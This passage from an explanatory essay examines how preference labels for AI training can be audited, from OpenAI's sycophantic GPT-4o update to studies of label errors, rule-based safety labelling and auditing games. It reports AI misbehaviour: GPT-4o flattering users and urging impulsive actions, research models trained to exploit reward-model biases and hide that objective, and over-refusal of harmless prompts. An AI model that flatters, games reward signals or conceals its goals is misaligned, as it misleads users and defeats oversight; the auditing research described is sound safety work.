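The clearest public case of this process in a commercial product involves user feedback. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began a rollback the next day that took about 24 hours. It reported at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

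OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

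An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores honest correction 0.2 points above agreement, and the user ratings score agreement 0.5 points above correction. With weights of 90% and 10%, correction leads by 0.13 points. With 60% and 40%, agreement leads by 0.08. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model agrees half the time, the best policy agrees 21% of the time with the first weights and 69% with the second, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

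OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its offline tests had good results, but none measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

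The user trial was a particularly weak check for flattery. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns in such trials. If users' ratings had taught the model to flatter, similar users in the trial would tend to rate the flattery highly too. The expert testers could notice the problem because they judged the model's behaviour directly instead of relying on how much users liked it.

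An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that retrained the model without the user ratings, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The ratings may therefore have mattered less than the other changes, or only in combination with them. OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

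## What an audit can establish

OpenAI could investigate the GPT-4o update using its own reward signals, test results and earlier versions of the model, while outsiders had little more than ChatGPT's answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the nature of an investigation depends first on whether the investigator can access the model's weights and training data, the logs of its use, or only its inputs and outputs. An audit of preference labels also depends on access. The auditor may have the released dataset, the means to have some pairs relabelled, the records of the labelling process, or only a model trained on the labels.

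| What the auditor has | Provenance | Reproducibility | Correctness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released data | Statistical hints of an AI labeller | Only if the dataset contains repeats | Contradictions, and items with a checkable answer | Hints, from the features labellers favoured |
| Means to relabel pairs | No | Yes, if the original labeller is available | Yes, if the auditor has labellers to trust | Partly, if the intended users do the relabelling |
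| Records of the labelling process | Yes, if the records are true | Yes, for steps that a program carries out | Shows which step to check | No |
| Trained model | No | No | No | Unwanted behaviour, but not its cause |

### Released data

A single click holds almost no trace of who made it, but many clicks together can. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained a program to tell AI judgments from human ones using only the scores and the texts they apply to. The program exploits AI judges' biases, such as a taste for length, polished wording and a confident tone. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human choices between two answers, it reached an F1 score of 63.9% for single labels and 85.0% for groups of 16 labels from the same source. (F1 combines the share of AI labels that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right.)

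To use the stronger version, an auditor must know which labels came from the same person, at least under a pseudonym. The auditor also needs known human and AI labels from a similar task to train the detector. At this accuracy, the detector's result could justify a closer look at a contractor's work, but not dismissing the contractor.

Correctness is harder to test, because a dataset with one choice per pair offers nothing to compare a label with except other labels. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, made that comparison for HH-RLHF. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, measures what one member contributes to a group by averaging the difference that member makes to every possible subgroup. For training data, an exact calculation would mean retraining a model on every subset of the dataset, which is impossible with 160,800 pairs. Song and colleagues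 use a shortcut that needs no training:

1. For each pair of replies, they find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. They show a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the conversation and both replies, and record how probable it finds the labeller's choice.
3. They repeat this with one of the 15 neighbours, including its label, placed first as an example, and calculate the change:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{choice} \mid \text{neighbour, conversation}) - \log P(\text{choice} \mid \text{conversation})$$

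4. They average the change over the 15 neighbours and compare the result with the neighbours' own averages.

The method flags pairs with unusually low or unusually high results. A low result means that similar cases made the label look less likely. A high result usually means that the model gave the label a very low probability until it was given some examples. Song and colleagues flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in HH-RLHF's test data.

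Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was objectively wrong. It judged the flagged pair's own label wrong, with or without the neighbour's, in 31.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% for random pairs. In the training data, the figures were 32.4% and 14.9%. In one flagged pair, a user who has been drinking asks whether they can drive. The labeller preferred a reply that suggests trying it out over one that recommends the bus.

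The audit therefore finds labels that Gemini rejects, but neither percentage is the error rate of HH-RLHF, because no person checked Gemini's verdicts. Gemini's instructions also put harmlessness above helpfulness, while Bai and colleagues' workers judged the two in separate tasks, so a worker who followed their own instructions could still be counted "at fault".

Using AI models to judge human labels is also circular if the purpose is to find out whether the labels reflect what people want. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the flagged test pairs too. Gemini found an error in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 60–68% of the comparisons, and all three did on 48%. If the judges had found errors at the same rates but decided independently, any two would have agreed on 53–57% and all three on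 33%, so they agreed only moderately more often than chance. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, and all three judges confirmed 38 of them.

Three other models disagreed with the human label on 73–83% of the errors that Gemini confirmed, compared with about 37% of all test labels. They also disagreed with 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, which weakens their support for Gemini's judgments. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models' agreement with Gemini may partly reflect habits that language models share.

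Retraining gives less circular evidence, because the original test labels come from people. A Qwen model trained on the uncleaned data matched 68.45% of them. Two models trained on data with the confirmed errors repaired matched 68.55% and 68.96%, so any benefit on ordinary test pairs was small.

Like Cleanlab, the method can't find a pattern of mistakes that most labellers share. An auditor can look for such patterns by describing the features that labellers favoured across the dataset, or by using SALVE to recover an instruction that would explain the labels. Someone still has to decide whether the pattern is unwanted.

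### Removing suspect labels

An auditor who can't prove which labels are wrong could still test whether training improves without the suspicious ones. Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 data-cleaning methods in *Clean First, Align Later*, a NeurIPS benchmark. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on original and cleaned versions of four datasets, then scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods.

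| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs whose label most of six public reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs whose label GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs that reward models trained on the same dataset fit worst | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
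| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removal by majority vote of the six reward models was the only method that beat no cleaning on all four datasets. On UltraFeedback, ten of the 13 methods made the average score worse.

Reversing the disputed labels was much worse than removing them, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 disputed and 50 undisputed pairs from HelpSteer2. Many of the disputed pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so reversing the label doesn't fix the pair. Some of the disputed labels were also correct.

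The winning method was less reliable in other settings. Across five base models and four datasets, it raised the average score in 15 of 20 combinations. With CPO, an alternative to DPO, it lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31. The reward model used to measure success was not one of the six used for voting, but it may favor the same kinds of responses.

Yeh and Li point out that these labels have no ground truth. Their benchmark therefore can't show how many errors a method found or how many good labels it discarded.

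### Relabelling a sample

Someone who can pay for new labels can measure agreement directly. Suppose that two labellers agree on about 73% of pairs, and an auditor wants an estimate that will be within 3 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time. The number of pairs needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27}{0.03^2} \approx 840$$

An auditor who picks pairs at random needs practically the same number for a dataset of 50,000 pairs as for one of five million. Halving the margin of error from 3 points to 1.5 takes four times as many pairs, and estimating each of ten subjects separately takes about 840 pairs per subject. Pairs from the same ranking provide less information because one person's carelessness can affect them all. If every ranking provides six pairs with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the auditor needs about 1,260 pairs instead of 840.

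An auditor cannot use these 840 pairs to detect a bias that both labellers share, such as a preference for longer answers. That requires pairs in which the correct choice is known, or pairs of answers edited to differ only in length. About 1,070 edited pairs would be enough to estimate the preference for longer answers to within 3 percentage points.

What an auditor learns depends on who relabels the data. The original labellers can show whether they would repeat their choices, though few datasets allow this consistency test. Experts can check whether the labels are correct. If they reject 80 of 500 randomly chosen labels, the error rate by their standard is 16%, give or take about 3 points. The people who will use the model are usually the best judges of validity, if the labels are meant to capture what those people want rather than what is true.

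Expert labels are expensive, so several methods combine a small trusted set with many doubtful labels. One approach, prediction-powered inference, has an AI model label the trusted pairs as well, which reveals how it differs from the trusted people. Suppose that an AI picks the longer answer in 65% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 trusted pairs, drawn at random from the same source, it does so 64% of the time, while people do so 55% of the time. The corrected estimate of people's preference is

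$$55\% + (65\% - 64\%) = 56\%$$

The AI's 9-point bias cancels out because it affects both numbers in brackets. The large set only corrects for chance variation in the small one.

The same idea works for training, with the gradient of the loss (the direction in which to adjust the model) in place of a percentage. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for unbiased methods of this kind, the variance of an estimate with $n$ trusted labels can't fall below a floor proportional to $1/n$, however many AI labels there are. For example, if the AI's labels and people's labels have a correlation of 0.8, adding AI labels can make 1,000 trusted labels as informative as about 2,800 at most.

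ABC-Align gets below that floor by accepting some of the AI's bias. It gives the trusted correction a weight

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the AI's bias and $S/n$ is the variance that would remain in the best unbiased estimate. If the typical random error is 3 points, a bias of 1 point gives a weight of 0.1 and a bias of 9 points gives 0.9. The method estimates these quantities during training. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods when human labels are scarce, with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

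That tradeoff makes sense for a developer who wants the best model, but an auditor who wants to measure the AI's bias should keep the full correction. In both cases, the quality of the trusted set limits the quality of the result.

### Records of the labelling process

An auditor can learn things from internal records that the finished labels don't show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists training documentation, scoring rubrics, logs of model outputs and reports of earlier reviews among the things an auditor may need. *Access Denied* (2025) calls access to such contextual material "outside-the-box" access, and cites complaints that external auditors typically struggle to get the information they need. With labelling records, an auditor can check which account made a label, when, and under which version of the instructions, although an account name doesn't prove that its owner made the choice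 without a chatbot.

For AI labels, a developer can design the process so that the records explain each choice. Lyu and Rahmani do this for safety labels with a method called Symbolic Preference Labeling. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, does not choose between the answers. It only fills in a form about each prompt and answer, which records the topic, whether the user asks for a method or for explicit steps, whether the request has an educational, historical or fictional purpose, whether the answer refuses, and so on. Eight fixed rules turn the form into a verdict. Six of them amount to this table:

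| The request, as the model reads it | Answer refuses | Answer gives information |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic with an educational, historical or fictional purpose, and no request for a method or steps | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic with a request for a method or steps | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance |

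The other two rules cover answers that neither refuse nor inform ("partial compliance") and refusals that direct people at risk of self-harm to help. The two answers' verdicts are then compared on a fixed ranking, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. If the verdicts match or no rule applies to one of the answers, the pair gets no label.

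Because the form has a limited number of fields, Lyu and Rahmani could check the rules completely. They used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same form. Of the 5,120 ways to fill in the form, 476 match no rule.

Of the 481 pairs, 11 ended in a tie and 5 had an answer that no rule covered, which left 465 labels. A program recomputed every label exactly from the stored forms without calling the language model again. Someone who disagrees with a label can therefore see whether the problem is in the reading of the prompt, a rule or the ranking.

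The weak point is the model's reading of the prompt. Six people filled in the prompt part of the form for 200 prompts, and Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's readings with the most common human answer. The model wrongly recorded a request for explicit steps in 43 of 182 prompts, and it never missed a real one. Suppose a student asks how nerve agents affect the body, and the model records a request for steps. The question moves from the second row of the table to the third, so the label now ranks a refusal above an informative answer. Anyone can recompute that label exactly, even though it is based on a misread prompt.

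The model also failed to produce a usable form for eight of the 200 prompts, instead refusing or urging the user to seek help. All eight were among the 22 self-harm prompts that the test set marked as harmful. The overall success rate of 96% therefore obscures a 36% failure rate on one of the most sensitive kinds of prompt.

Some labels depend on how the prompt is read. An earlier version of the method produced a separate reading of the prompt for each answer, and the two readings differed in 291 of the 481 pairs. When Lyu and Rahmani used the same reading for both answers, 65 of the 465 labels reversed. Using readings from a second language model reversed 46 labels and left another 10 pairs without a label, while readings from a third reversed 40 and left another 29 without one.

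To see the effect on a policy, they trained Gemma-4-12B-it on the 465 pairs with DPO, using five random seeds. Its refusal rate fell from 45.2% to 40.8% on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and from 86.1% to 85.0% on toxic prompts. In a separate comparison on 443 of the pairs, training on rule-based labels led to a refusal rate on harmless prompts 5.1 percentage points lower than training the same model on labels from Llama acting as an ordinary judge. There was no detectable difference on toxic prompts.

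That comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary judge, because the rule-based labeller selected the pairs. The program that counted refusals looked only for typical phrases near the start of an answer, so the results don't show whether the answers were useful or safe. Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether human auditors find more errors when they have the stored forms.

### The trained model

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested what auditors can find when they have only the finished model, as sometimes happens, and in easier situations. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. One of the invented biases, quoted in *Diff Mining* (2026), is that reward models give recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate.

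Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. Because only one team lacked the samples, its failure may also be due to differences in skill or other kinds of access.

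AI agents have since repeated the exercise many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it 42% of the time. The most important tools were those that searched the training data by meaning and examined the model's internal activity. Anthropic had used this exercise while developing the agents, so they may do worse on unfamiliar models.

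This is good evidence that training data help auditors, but it probably overstates how much preference labels would reveal. The invented documents state the biases in plain English, so an auditor could find them by searching for "reward model". A preference dataset with the same bias would contain only recipes, and the auditor would have to notice that the ones with chocolate tend to be preferred.

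The preference labels may also omit some of the biases that a model learns to exploit. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model organism from an open Llama model, using DPO to teach it to exploit the biases. They left five biases out of the preference pairs, but the model learned to exploit those too, because it had been trained on documents that described them. An audit of the pairs alone would have missed all five.

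Without training data, auditors have had mixed success. Once the rebuilt model had learned to conceal its objective, conversations with it revealed almost nothing, even when the questioner was an automated system that had been told what the objective was. An auditor who also has an earlier version of the model can do better. *Diff Mining* compares how the two versions score possible next words. The words that stood out were "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases.

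*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of audit on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or promoting itself. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspect the model's internal activity did less well overall.

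The best tool helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training in concealment. Models trained on preference labels also learn from examples, so the lower success rates are probably the better guide for auditing them.

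Auditors can sometimes learn more by bargaining for data or computing power than for more access to a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) finds that access can bring diminishing returns and that data and computing power can partly replace it. Access mattered more for detecting manipulation and lies, while data and computing power mattered more for traditional fairness audits.

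Even a successful audit of a finished model shows only what the model does. Flattery could come from the preference labels, from earlier training text, or from how the developer combined its reward signals. To investigate the labels, an auditor needs the data and has to verify it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) distinguishes checking whether the developer used the data it disclosed from checking whether it disclosed everything it used. An auditor with access to the model can test the first by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the disclosed texts with those it assigns to texts it was never trained on.

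### Costs and privacy

Some of these checks require few resources. Repeating 840 pairs would add about 0.5% to the labelling for a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. Song and colleagues' method scored all 160,800 training pairs in about 2.4 hours on four A100 chips, and then needed 8,500 calls to Gemini instead of 160,800. Audits of finished models require more resources because, as Anthropic notes, they take a lot of researchers' time.

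Recording who made each label could also expose the labellers. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that linking ratings to individuals may raise privacy concerns in sensitive tasks, and that questions about topics such as sexual orientation raise more. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) says that models which learn individual labellers' preferences raise valid concerns about anonymity. A contractor who judges hundreds of answers about abortion or immigration could leave a fairly clear record of their politics, which an employer could trace to them.

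Most of the tests here need only a number for each labeller, not a name or a profile. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about faces, replaced workers' marketplace IDs with random ones and published their age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity with their consent. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual medical labels under random IDs usually carries little risk, since the labellers are mostly professionals who have agreed to take part. That argument assumes imprecise timestamps, but an auditor checking whether labels drifted during a stressful month needs dates. Recording the week of each label instead of the minute would probably protect the labellers' privacy and still let the auditor check for drift.

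Developers can also measure the risk of labellers being identified before they publish. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) checked the personal details in eight brain-imaging datasets and found two potentially identifiable people among 3,662. These were research participants, so the rate for labellers could differ. *When the Majority is Wrong* found that questions about people's online preferences helped to predict their ratings and were less invasive than extensive demographic questions, so they may be useful where labellers' backgrounds matter.

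If publishing even random labeller IDs seems too risky, the company could keep the records and let an auditor run the tests there. The auditor would publish only the results, such as how often labellers agreed and what share of the labels came from the ten busiest labellers. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, but they would learn more than they could from the labels alone.
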